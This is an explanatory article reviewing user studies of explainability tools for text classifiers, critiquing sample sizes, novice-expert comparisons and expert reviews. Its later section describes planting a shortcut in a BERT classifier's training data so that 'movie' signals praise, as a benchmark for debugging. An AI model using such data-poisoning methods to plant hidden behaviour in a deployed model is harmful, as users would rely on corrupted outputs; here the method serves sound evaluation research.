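At least 80% of participants succeeded at each explanation task. On tasks that involved reading a chart, however, participants succeeded if they displayed the explanation and interpreted it aloud, even if their interpretation was wrong. They had also just watched a video showing how to read each kind of chart.

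The success rates may also be based on fewer people than the 20 given in the results table. According to the appendix, half of the participants were assigned the three single-chart tasks and the other half a task combining all three charts. If so, the 80% for KernelSHAP means eight people out of ten, with a Wilson interval of 49% to 94%.

Novices rated the explanations more highly than experts did (p = 0.082). The researchers split the average satisfaction scores at the median and compared the groups using logistic regression, which gives 0.082 if seven of the ten novices and three of the ten experts were in the upper half. With eight and two, the p-value would be 0.013, and with six and four, 0.37, so a change of one person in each group could have made the result statistically significant or far from it. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives 0.18 for seven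 and three.

Splitting scores at the median also loses information, because a person just above the median counts the same as one who gives the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the loss is equivalent to discarding about a third of the participants.

Even a clear difference in satisfaction would not have shown that novices understood more. Participants agreed most strongly with the statements that the explanations were useful and that they showed how accurate the model was, yet none of the three charts gives the model's overall accuracy. The experts complained that the explanations were incomplete and lacked detail, and they may have been right. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes research in which novices gained less from explanations than experts but were more prone to "illusory satisfaction".

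The trust results are weaker still. Abarca and colleagues checked whether the questions measured the same thing with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of questions k and the average correlation r between them:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The ten trust questions had an alpha of 0.60, which implies an average correlation between questions of only 0.13. This is unsurprising, because some questions were about the explanations and others were about the person, such as whether they tend to trust automated systems. A novice who trusts machines in general would have scored higher before seeing any explanation. At a reliability of 0.60, random error also shrinks a true gap of one standard deviation to √0.60, or 0.77, so detecting it takes 1.7 times as many people.

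The researchers write that explanations improved participants' confidence and their sense that they could predict the model. But every participant saw explanations, so the study had no baseline for measuring improvement.

A study with ten people per group can reliably detect only very large differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly this many people:

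n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

With ten people per group, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect is 1.25 standard deviations, or about 1.3 after a correction for small samples. With a difference that large, the average person in the higher group would outscore 90% of the lower group. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, a study would need about 63 people per group.

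### A test that nearly everyone passed

Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested understanding directly in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. ELIA is a website that shows how a seven-billion-parameter language model produced its output. One page has a heat map of how strongly each input word influenced each output word. Another compares the model's internal state with its typical states for different kinds of task, and a third traces paths through the network. A second AI model describes each chart in words.

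Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Those with the least experience of language models got 95% right on average, the intermediate group 98% and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the written descriptions helped close the gap between novices and experts.

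The test was too easy to support this. With nine questions, the average novice missed less than half a question, so experts had almost no room to do better. Suppose that an expert's odds of answering any question correctly are four times a novice's. The gap in their scores then depends on how hard the questions are:

| Questions | Novices correct | Experts correct | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
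| Easy | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| Medium | 80% | 94% | 14 |
| Hard | 50% | 80% | 30 |

The ELIA scores look like the top row. They are compatible with a large difference in skill, and also with none.

The correlation is just as inconclusive. With 18 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.67. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would have detected it only about 22% of the time, and a study would need about 85 people to detect it 80% of the time.

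Even if novices and experts had scored equally on a hard test, the researchers could not have concluded that the written descriptions closed a gap, because they had no version of ELIA without the descriptions. Novices might have been able to answer the questions from the charts alone. Students also relied on the facilitator for context, which may have helped the less experienced ones most.

A better test might have used the mistakes in the descriptions. Eidt and Feldhus automatically checked 204 claims that the second AI model had made about heat maps, and 23 failed. A question based on one of the failed claims would show whether people compare the text with the heat map or just repeat the text. Experts might well do better on such a question.

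The heat map had the lowest median rating of any feature for ease of use, 3 out of 5, and students said that static heat maps confused them. It linked every input word to every output word, so it was more complicated than a heat map of a review. But if computer science students struggle with it, colours alone may not be enough to explain a language model's written output to the public.

### An image study that found no expert advantage

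*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared novices and experts on a test with more room for differences between them. The test concerned parts of an image-recognition network that respond strongly to some pictures and weakly to others. Participants saw example images that produced a strong response, then chose which of two new photographs would also produce one. The examples were either photographs or synthetic images generated to provoke the strongest possible response.

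In the experiment that compared the groups, 13 lay people and ten experts each answered 160 main questions. When participants saw nine examples each of strong and weak responses, they chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between experts and lay people (p = 0.44), and neither did the advantage of photographs over synthetic images (p = 0.53).

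Borowski and colleagues had expected experts to do better. They suggest that future studies may not need experts and could recruit more lay people instead. This is reasonable for their task, which mostly requires noticing what pictures have in common. They told lay participants to look for a computer program's "favorite images", and everyone learned the right answer after each question. Knowing how a network works is little help with this task, but it should help a great deal in deciding whether a sentiment classifier's mistake comes from mislabelled training data or from the way it splits up words.

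The result also does not show that the groups were equal. The test statistic corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, and the 95% confidence interval extends beyond one standard deviation. The researchers divided the experts further into those who knew about this type of network, those who had read about synthetic images and those who had used them. They found no clear trend, but some subgroups had only one member.

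### Does the tool help one group more?

Most of these comparisons ask which group scores higher with the tool. Someone choosing a tool usually wants to know which group it helps more. The answers can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| Group | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Benefit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced users | 80% | 85% | +5 |
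| Novices | 60% | 75% | +15 |

Advanced users score higher both with and without the tool, but novices gain three times as much from it. If everyone in a study has the tool, researchers see only the 85% and the 75%, and could easily conclude that the tool suits advanced users better.

A difference in benefit is called an interaction, and it is much harder to detect than a difference between groups. Suppose that each of the four cells in the table contains n different people, whose scores have a standard deviation of σ. Let A stand for the average score of the advanced users and N for that of the novices:

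difference between groups = (A with + A without) / 2 − (N with + N without) / 2

difference in benefit = (A with − A without) − (N with − N without)

The group difference has a standard error of σ/√n. The interaction has a standard error of 2σ/√n, because it adds the random error in all four averages without halving anything. The sample needed grows with the square of the standard error, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a group difference of the same size. If the interaction is half as large, which is often more realistic, it takes sixteen times as many.

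| What the study should detect | Size, in standard deviations | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups | 0.5 | 126 |
| Difference in benefit | 0.5 | 502 |
| Difference in benefit | 0.25 | 2,010 |

Half of these people would have to be advanced users, and few researchers could find a thousand engineers who have debugged a text classifier.

Testing everyone both with and without the tool reduces the number of participants needed, because each person's general ability cancels out. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference in benefit of half a standard deviation between novices and advanced users takes 126 people in total. If they correlate at 0.8, it takes about 50. The drawback, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, is the effect of practice. If novices improve more with practice than advanced users do, and everyone uses the tool second, the tool will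 seem to help novices more even if it does nothing.

The difficulty of the questions can also create an apparent interaction. If a tool multiplies everyone's odds of a correct answer by four, novices who start at 50% rise to 80%, while advanced users who start at 80% rise to 94%. The novices' gain is about twice as large in percentage points (30 versus 14), even though both groups improve equally in odds. Both measures are valid, so researchers should choose one before they see the results. They should also avoid questions that advanced users can already answer.

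Studies often take the shortcut of testing the benefit separately in each group. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study of 36 people who used a system that builds models automatically. Only the machine learning experts gained a better understanding of how the system learned. This may well be true, since following a learning process takes some background. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another would not be enough to establish it. If experts gain 10 points with a margin of error of 8, and novices gain 5 points with the same margin, only the experts' gain is significant. But the difference between the two gains is 5 points with a margin of about 11, so it is not significant.

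Researchers can decide at random who gets the tool, but not who is an expert. Experts may also differ from novices in age, education or interest in the task, and any of these could explain why one group benefits more. Researchers sometimes also treat the two groups differently. Borowski and colleagues, for example, paid experts €15 an hour and lay people €10, and gave the lay people simpler instructions.

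### Where to draw the line

The labels "novice" and "expert" mean something different in nearly every study.

| Study | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Spinner and colleagues | Doctoral students with basic knowledge of machine learning who had never built a neural network | Developers, including students, who knew the software |
| Borowski and colleagues | Lay people | People who knew about or had worked with image-recognition networks |
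| Eidt and Feldhus | Undergraduates with little experience of language models | Undergraduates with more experience |
| Abarca and colleagues | "ML novices", without further definition | "ML experts", without further definition |

A doctoral student who had read about image-recognition networks but never built one could have been classed as a novice in the first study and an expert in the second. This makes it risky to combine the studies or to treat differences between their results as evidence about the tools.

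Putting people in the wrong group also makes the difference between novices and experts look smaller within a study. If a fifth of the supposed novices are really experts and a fifth of the supposed experts are novices, a true gap of 10 points appears as 10 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2), or 6 points. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 2.8 times as many people.

Self-rated expertise is likely to cause such errors, because a student who has just finished a first course may feel more confident than an engineer who knows how much can go wrong. In Collaris and colleagues' study of charts, participants who reported knowing more about AI gave slightly fewer correct answers. It is safer to ask participants what they have done, for example when they last trained a text classifier and what they changed after finding an error. A researcher could then set a short task, such as working out from a table of results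 which kind of mistake a classifier makes most often.

Finer categories of expertise do not help if they leave hardly anyone in each. *AIDE* (2024), a study of example-based explanations, collected ratings from 13 advanced participants, 12 intermediate ones, five beginners and three experts. A different answer from one expert would have moved that group's result by 33 percentage points. With so few people, it makes more sense to keep expertise as a score or to report each person's result.

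The kind of expertise matters, as well as the amount. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) studied a classifier that labels statements by the US central bank as favouring tighter policy, looser policy or neither, a task close to sentiment analysis. Three programs rewrote the statements to try to change the classifier's label. Native English speakers rated the fluency of the rewritten statements from 1 to 5, and central bank employees rated a small sample for both fluency and plausibility.

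| Program | Fluency, lay raters | Fluency, bank employees | Plausibility, bank employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 2.48 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 3.44 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 3.96 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

Lay people and bank employees nearly agreed about fluency, and Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that lay ratings of fluency can be reliable even in specialist fields. The evidence is limited because the bank employees saw only five of the 100 original statements. The choice of statements affected the ratings more than the choice of raters did, as lay people gave RELITC 3.43 across all 100 statements but 3.96 on those five.

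RELITC produced the most fluent sentences, but they contained misused financial terms, and the bank employees found Polyjuice's sentences more plausible. Lay raters might have missed those errors, but the researchers asked them only about fluency, which any native speaker can judge.

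## What specialists said about visual tools for sentiment models

Designers of visual tools often consult machine learning specialists, much as Dobiczek and colleagues consulted bank employees. The designers let a few specialists try a new tool, then report what the specialists said. These expert reviews are the usual evidence that a tool gives advanced users hints for improving a classifier.

### Inside the network, or starting from its mistakes

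Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced RNNVis, a tool for LSTMs and similar networks. The running summary that such a network keeps is a list of numbers called hidden units. RNNVis calculates how much each word changes each unit on average:

response of a unit to a word = average of (value after reading the word − value before)

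If a unit rises by 0.4 at one occurrence of "awful" and by 0.6 at another, its response to "awful" is the average, 0.5. The tool groups units that respond to similar words, draws each group as a "memory chip", and links the chip to a cloud of those words. This shows the user which kinds of words the model has learned to distinguish.

*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNLPVis, a visual tool for several types of network that follows words through the network's layers. The tool adds random noise to the numbers that represent a word at one layer and measures how much the prediction changes. A large change means the word still matters at that layer. Each word is shown as a line whose thickness shows its contribution and whose colour shows the label it supports. In one example, the line for "good" turns negative at the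 sixth layer, where the word takes in information from "n't".

*iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) presents a tool for finding patterns in a classifier's mistakes. It searches for words that occur in texts with a high error rate and lists them as rules, such as "contains 'isis'", with the error rate and the number of texts. Users can open those texts, see SHAP scores for the words, and test groups of their own, such as all female pronouns. The search saves users from guessing where the errors are, but it can also find patterns that arose by chance. It usually narrows the candidates to fewer than 500 words. If 500 words had nothing to do with the errors, about 25 would still pass a test at the 5% level.

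### Who the experts were and what they did

| Tool | Specialists | Task |
|---|---|---|
| RNNVis | Two published machine learning researchers and two graduate students | Watch a demonstration, explore two sentiment models and guess which was more accurate |
| DeepNLPVis | Five developers with one to ten years' experience of language models | Explore an example together with the researchers and give opinions; two of the five had also worked through case studies |
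| iSEA | Three research engineers who specialised in language processing | Follow a tutorial, look for errors in a Twitter sentiment model while thinking aloud, and answer questions, all in 45 minutes |

Only the RNNVis review included a question with a right answer. All four specialists chose the more accurate model, which would happen one time in 16 if they were guessing. They explained that it had picked up more of the obvious negative words. But they all judged the same two models, so the result is weak evidence about other pairs. If they saw the models in training order, they might also have assumed the later one was an improvement.

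The DeepNLPVis developers needed 25.5 minutes on average to get used to the tool, and their interviews lasted 50 to 70 minutes. A study that gives people only half an hour with a similar tool would mostly measure how quickly they learn it.

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are trying to find out and what they conclude as they go. The three iSEA engineers spent most of their time reading individual tweets and thinking about the SHAP scores. Two also spent a lot of time grouping words, while the third preferred the statistics.

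### The hints, and whether anyone acted on them

The most useful hint in the RNNVis paper came from a co-author rather than the four reviewers. The co-author was examining a model trained on Yelp restaurant reviews. Its cloud of negative words contained "never" and "not" but lacked "bad" and "worst", though these complaints were common enough to appear in the data. The co-author suspected that the model handled positive and negative reviews unequally. The team then found about three positive reviews for every negative one in the data. After they balanced the data and retrained the model, its test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

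Counting the labels would have revealed the same imbalance in seconds. The display helped somewhat by prompting the check, but a developer who routinely counts labels would have gained less from it.

One of the DeepNLPVis developers found two kinds of problem in a BERT model trained on film reviews. The model treated "superficial" as negative until the last layer, where it became positive. The training data contained "a superficial way" with a positive label and "the superficial way" with a negative one, so he corrected the labels. The model also treated "dvd" as a negative word. The word occurred in 39 negative texts and 14 positive ones, and he concluded that the model had learned a misleading shortcut from too few examples. He deleted it from all 53 texts.

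The second hint, about "dvd", is less convincing, because a reviewer who tells people to wait for the DVD is probably not recommending the film. The word may therefore be informative, as "problems" was in Qu and colleagues' product reviews. The same developer had accepted a similar pattern for "care", which occurred in 191 negative texts and 100 positive ones, because reviewers write phrases like "who cares". The display drew his attention to both words, but he had to decide which one was a fault. Accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92% after he both edited the data and added a module to the network, so it is unclear from these figures whether deleting "dvd" helped.

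Two of the iSEA engineers suspected that some groups of tweets had wrong labels, but the paper does not report that anyone checked. Its most detailed hints come from "Bob", an imaginary product manager invented to illustrate the tool. Bob finds that the model treats "isis" as a sign of negative sentiment even in neutral news reports. This fault is plausible, and a developer could look for more neutral examples to add, but the example shows only what the designers could find with their own tool.

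### A tool that fitted the work but did not improve the model

Nelen (2024) built a tool called HELMET for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, and tested it with nine data scientists at the publisher Elsevier. HELMET shows how certain a large language model was of each word it wrote, which input words influenced it, and why it chose one word over another. The examples came from a test of fairness, not sentiment.

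All nine participants said the tool fitted their way of working, and eight said it would help them analyse errors. They generally felt the explanations helped them understand how the model worked, but gave all three types low ratings for showing how accurate the model was. One participant said it would be good to know "what the problem is that it can solve". Nelen concluded that the explanations did not provide the insights needed to improve accuracy.

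This negative conclusion rests on opinions too. The task was simpler than the participants' own work, and nobody tried to make a model more accurate. Nelen recommends that a future study first measure a baseline and then ask people to use explanations to improve the output. Asking about accuracy separately was still useful, because a study that asked only about attractiveness and workflow would have looked like a clear success. On a standard questionnaire, HELMET's attractiveness was excellent compared with 452 other product evaluations.

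### Data scientists who explained the faults away

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, had a better way to test whether tools give people hints, because they knew what participants should find. They used census records and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They interviewed six data scientists about problems at work and built six such problems into an exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so that being 38 seemed to predict a high income.

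Eleven data scientists explored the data, some with SHAP and the others with a model simple enough that the effect of each input could be drawn as a curve. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems. That is low, given that the researchers asked a question about each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four people noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same job category. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

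One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart showed this person the planted defect, but they took it for a fact about income.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the names swapped, so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others, but were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and about as willing to use the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not. When asked what the score on the chart for a single prediction meant, 5.6% gave an accurate answer and 54.6% did not understand it at all.

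People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and to be more cautious about using the model.

The exact figures may not apply to sentiment models. A heat map of a review has no axis to misread, and a developer can recognise an odd word more easily than an odd spike at age 38. But developers can also accept a heat map without questioning it. The 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues found that practitioners were faster but less accurate with such tools. The researchers point to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

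### Why praise is weak evidence

The five people who evaluated DeepNLPVis had earlier told the researchers what they wanted from such a tool. Consulting future users is good design practice, but these five were likely to be pleased with a tool built to their requests. Reviewers who had not been consulted would better show whether it suits other people.

People tend to favour an interviewer's work even when they had no part in designing it. In 450 interviews in Bangalore for *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) found that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. If everyone had to choose between the two, about 71% would pick the one they believed was the interviewer's.

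Newness has a similar effect. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of people preferred the one labelled "new". They also made slightly fewer errors with some of the "new" products, including 9.7% fewer misses with the mouse, so measuring performance reduces the problem but does not remove it. People showed the bias whether they were enthusiastic or wary about technology.

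Experts may praise a tool for an insight that its designers showed them in a demonstration. Before the reviewers tried RNNVis, the researchers showed them a case study comparing an LSTM with an older kind of network. One reviewer then praised the tool for showing how LSTMs retain information over long stretches of text. He may well have been convinced, but he was endorsing the designers' finding rather than making his own.

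None of the three reviews compared the tool with another. This matters especially for iSEA, because the engineers spent most of their time reading tweets, and a searchable list of misclassified tweets might have served them nearly as well. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overgeneralised from three interviews, and plan to compare iSEA with existing tools. Researchers could reduce flattery and novelty bias in such a comparison by calling the tools A and B and having someone other than the designers run the sessions.

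Ming and colleagues nevertheless write that their case studies and interviews "demonstrated the effectiveness" of RNNVis. Reviewers commented that the design was attractive and that the tool would be helpful for debugging, but none of the four is reported to have debugged anything with it.

### What a few specialists can reveal

Specialists are scarce, but even a few can reveal a common fault in a tool, so expert reviews are still worth running. One RNNVis reviewer mistook the memory chips for layers of the network. An iSEA engineer struggled to interpret rules based on prepositions. A participant in Kaur and colleagues' study complained that the charts used different scales, a flaw that led others to misjudge how much each fact mattered. With test scores alone, the designers would have known that people were making mistakes but would have had to guess why.

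Specialists also suggested uses that the designers may not have planned to test. One HELMET participant wanted to show explanations to project partners without the clutter of code. A DeepNLPVis developer thought the tool could help explain a model to the product team that had to maintain it. Both uses could be good reasons to adopt a tool, even though neither would make a classifier more accurate.

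*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) describes interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text data at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability. This suggests that a modest number of interviews can uncover the main problems in a workplace, though people at another company may have different ones.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices, while efficiency and caution drove the experts. An expert who closes a heat map after two minutes without finding anything may have decided that it isn't worth the time. An interviewer can ask why the visit was short, which a log wouldn't show.

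### Sorting hints from compliments

Researchers could get more out of these sessions by coding every remark about the classifier on four questions:

- **Is it specific?** It should name a word, a type of text or a part of the model, so that two developers would look in the same place.
- **Is it true?** Someone has to check, whether by counting labels, testing new sentences or retraining the model. Until then, the code is "unchecked".
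- **Is it new?** It should be missing from a list of suspected faults that the participant and the development team wrote before the session.
- **Is it actionable?** It should state or clearly imply a change that the team could make.

The table applies these questions to three remarks from the reviews and case studies.

| Remark | Specific? | True? | New? | Actionable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Yelp model misses words such as "bad" and may handle negative reviews less well | Yes | Partly confirmed: the data were unbalanced, but the paper does not give separate accuracy for negative reviews | Apparently, though counting labels would have revealed the imbalance | Yes, by balancing the data |
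| The film-review model has learned a misleading shortcut from "dvd" | Yes | Unsettled: the word may be a real sign of a poor review | Apparently | Yes, by deleting the word or adding examples |
| Some groups of tweets may have wrong labels | No, as reported, because it names no tweets | Unchecked | Unknown | Only after someone identifies the tweets |

One RNNVis reviewer said that the tool "provides intuitive information on what is happening in sentiment models". This is general praise and doesn't count as a hint, because it names no fault and suggests no change. The remark about age 38 in Kaur and colleagues' study is harder to code. It was specific and described the model's behaviour correctly, but the speaker saw nothing wrong. Coders should count a remark as a hint only if the speaker presents the behaviour as a possible fault or proposes a change.

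Two people should code the remarks independently, without knowing which tool the speaker used. They should count a hint once for each person who gives it. They should also report how many different hints the group gave, since five people who notice the same mislabelled sentence have found only one fault. They should report false hints too, because a developer may spend an afternoon disproving each one.

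## Measuring whether users' suggestions improve the classifier

Researchers can code users' spoken hints to separate specific suggestions from compliments. To find out whether a suggestion helps, they have to change the classifier and measure the result. Several experiments have done this, and their results depend heavily on which texts they tested on.

### Deleting words that should not count

*Why Should I Trust You?* describes an experiment in which crowd workers tried to repair the paper's religion classifier, which sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism partly by authors' names and header text. Its accuracy on religious web pages was only 57.3%. The workers had no machine learning expertise and did not know about the web pages.

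Each worker saw ten posts, with ten words that LIME had picked out in each, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The experiment had three rounds:

1. Ten workers marked words, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them, once for each worker.
2. Five new workers examined each of the ten new classifiers, which produced 50 more.
3. Five more workers examined each of those, which produced 250.

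Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds. The paper graphs the increase without giving a final figure, but the researchers' own cleaned version scored 69.0%. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three people could produce a better classifier in under 11 minutes of work.

Workers removed about 200 words when an algorithm picked posts that together covered many influential words, compared with 157 when the posts were random. Accuracy also rose more with the algorithm's selection. But no group deleted words without LIME's help, and people who saw only the posts might also have crossed out the authors' names.

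An author's name is clearly irrelevant to whether a post is about atheism. Irrelevant words are harder to identify in sentiment classification, because a word that looks irrelevant can be useful. A worker who saw that "problems" counted as praise in Qu and colleagues' classifier would probably delete it, and the classifier would lose useful evidence.

### Switching off parts of a network

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used crowd workers' answers to decide which features of a convolutional network to switch off. The network's final layer took 30 features as input, each of which responded to certain short phrases. For each feature, a word cloud showed the phrases that activated it most, such as "love my" and "loves his". Ten workers said which label each cloud suggested. If the majority did not choose the label that the feature supported in the network, the researchers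 switched the feature off and retrained the final layer.

They first checked whether people could judge features this way, using networks trained on only 500 Yelp reviews so that some features would be poor. The original networks had an average F1 score of 0.732. Switching off the ten features that workers rated highest lowered it to 0.676, while switching off the ten rated lowest raised it to 0.743. The ratings were clearly informative, but the gain was small compared with the differences between the three networks tested (a standard deviation of 0.04). The method worked less well on LSTMs, where switching off the ten best-rated features left the score almost unchanged. This may be because the word clouds represented those features badly.

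In another experiment, the researchers tested the repaired networks on texts from the same source as the training data and on texts from other sources. The religion web pages used in this experiment came from the LIME study.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts about religion | Posts from the same newsgroups | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts about religion | Religion web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
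| Clothing reviews | Other clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Clothing reviews | Reviews of mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

The religion networks got worse on familiar texts and much better on unfamiliar ones. The workers' votes had switched off about 14 of the 30 features, including some that responded to names such as Keith and Gregg. For sentiment, the votes switched off only six, including one that responded to "my … year old", which is common in positive clothing reviews because parents write that their child loves something. The gains on music and mixed products were statistically significant but tiny, because most of the features were already relevant. The researchers did not try switching off the same number of features at random, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change was due to the workers' judgement.

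People's feedback can also make a classifier worse. In a test on abusive language, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured how much the rate of texts wrongly labelled abusive differed between those that mentioned men and those that mentioned women. Following the workers' votes raised this measure of bias from 0.232 to 0.303. Workers had kept features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive but also lead the network to associate girls with abuse. The same procedure reduced bias from 0.250 to 0.163 in a classifier that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses'.

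### Practitioners who improved the wrong score

People with machine learning training had similar problems in an experiment reported in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019). The 25 participants had taken a machine learning course or built models. Each got a sentiment classifier trained on 400 film reviews and decided whether it should keep or drop each of 56 words. For each word, the screen showed ten snippets from reviews and the classifier's F1 score with and without the word, measured on 100 other reviews.

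Participants dropped about half of the words, but this didn't improve the classifier. The average score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews that weren't used to make the choices. The paper reports that this fall was not statistically significant, although the average and spread it gives suggest otherwise.

With 100 reviews, classifying one more correctly by chance raises accuracy by one percentage point. Someone who sees that score while making 56 decisions will tend to keep changes that happen to improve accuracy on those reviews. But participants said they had paid little attention to the score, rating its importance at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own knowledge of the word.

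Wu and colleagues also simulated such decisions 97,200 times, with various classifiers and types of text. On average, the changes helped slightly when only 500 texts were available for building and adjusting the classifier, and hurt slightly when there were 5,000. This fits the results on clothing reviews. A classifier that already has plenty of good data and no glaring fault gains little from people's opinions about single words.

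### Using the same data twice

Even if users never see a score, a display can lead them to repeat the classifier's own mistakes back to it. This happens in three steps:

1. The classifier learns from its training reviews that a word matters, perhaps by accident.
2. The display shows this to a user, whose opinion moves towards it.
3. The user reports that opinion, and the classifier treats it as new evidence.

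The accidental pattern has now influenced the model twice. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem with 48 university students and researchers. Its model predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products. The model had to learn about 824 words and phrases from only 500 training reviews, so accidental patterns were likely.

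Participants moved sliders to estimate the probability that each of 70 words was relevant to the rating. After three exclusions, 23 people had sliders that started at zero, and 22 had sliders that started at the model's estimate. The starting point influenced their answers. For example, the model gave "heavy" a probability of 0.20, and people who saw this estimate answered 0.36 on average, compared with 0.52 for those who started at zero.

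To correct for this, Daee and colleagues assumed that users combine the estimate they see with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability p divided by 1 − p:

user's odds = model's odds × weight of the user's own knowledge

Dividing the user's odds by the model's odds isolates the user's contribution. Suppose the model shows 0.80, which is odds of 4, and the user leaves the slider there. The user's knowledge then has a weight of 4/4, or 1, so the estimate stays at 0.80. Without this correction, the model would multiply its odds of 4 by the user's 4 to get 16, and its estimate would rise to 0.94 although the user had added no information. If the user moves the slider to 0.90 (odds of 9), the weight is 9/4, or 2.25, and the corrected estimate is 0.90.

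The table gives the average squared gap between predicted and real ratings on 4,649 new reviews.

| Feedback | Squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Sliders starting at zero | 1.749 |
| Sliders starting at the model's estimate, uncorrected | 1.744 |
| Sliders starting at the model's estimate, corrected | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people who had seen the estimates. Without it, seeing the estimates made almost no difference, so nearly all of the initial gain came from what people already knew about language. Similarly, in *Interactive Prior Elicitation of Feature Similarities for Small Sample Size Prediction* (2016), ten students with no special training improved two models by judging which words were similar, but an interactive display was not significantly better than an ordinary one.

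The correction may remove too much. People whose sliders started at zero also agreed somewhat with the model (a correlation of 0.33), presumably because both gave weight to words like "great". Among people who saw the estimates, the correction cut the correlation from 0.46 to about zero, so it probably removed some of their own knowledge as well as what they had copied from the estimates. All the results also come from a single split of the reviews into training and test sets, and another split might give a different gain.

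### Planting a defect

In these experiments, nobody had a complete list of the model's faults, so the researchers could not count the ones people missed. Planting a known defect solves this problem. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) did this with film reviews in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*. They removed every negative sentence containing "movie" from the training data and trained a BERT classifier on the rest. It learned to treat "movie" as a sign of praise, and its accuracy on test sentences containing the word was 47.5%, about the same as guessing. A heat map of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" showed "movie" as evidence for the positive label.

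Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contain the word. If the classifier would otherwise get 90% of them right, the defect lowers its overall accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook.

Idahl and colleagues set out requirements for a user study but did not run one. Researchers should check that the classifier has learned the defect added to its training data, by comparing it with one trained on the original data. The defect should also look natural. An earlier study inserted "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones at random places, which made the sentences ungrammatical, so readers could spot them without any explanation.

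The study should also have users find the affected sentences themselves. Someone who reads 20 random sentences has at most a 49% chance of seeing at least one that contains "movie" (1 − 0.967²⁰), so a study that shows only affected sentences makes the tool look better than it is.

Before recruiting anyone, it is worth checking that the display can reveal the defect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how to do this by planting a word, confirming that the classifier uses it, and seeing whether the scoring method ranks it near the top. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports an automatic test on classifiers that combine images and text. Its method flagged 73.8% of the cases with a planted text shortcut and raised no false alarms, but the groups of inputs were small (at most 15 each).

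### Defects found, false alarms and accuracy

A study with planted defects can report four measures:

- **Defects found** is the share of the planted defects that a user identifies.
- **False alarms** are the suspected faults that turn out not to be faults.
- **Change in held-out accuracy** compares the classifier before and after the repair on texts set aside from the same source as the training data.
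- **Change in shifted accuracy** makes the same comparison on texts from another source or period.

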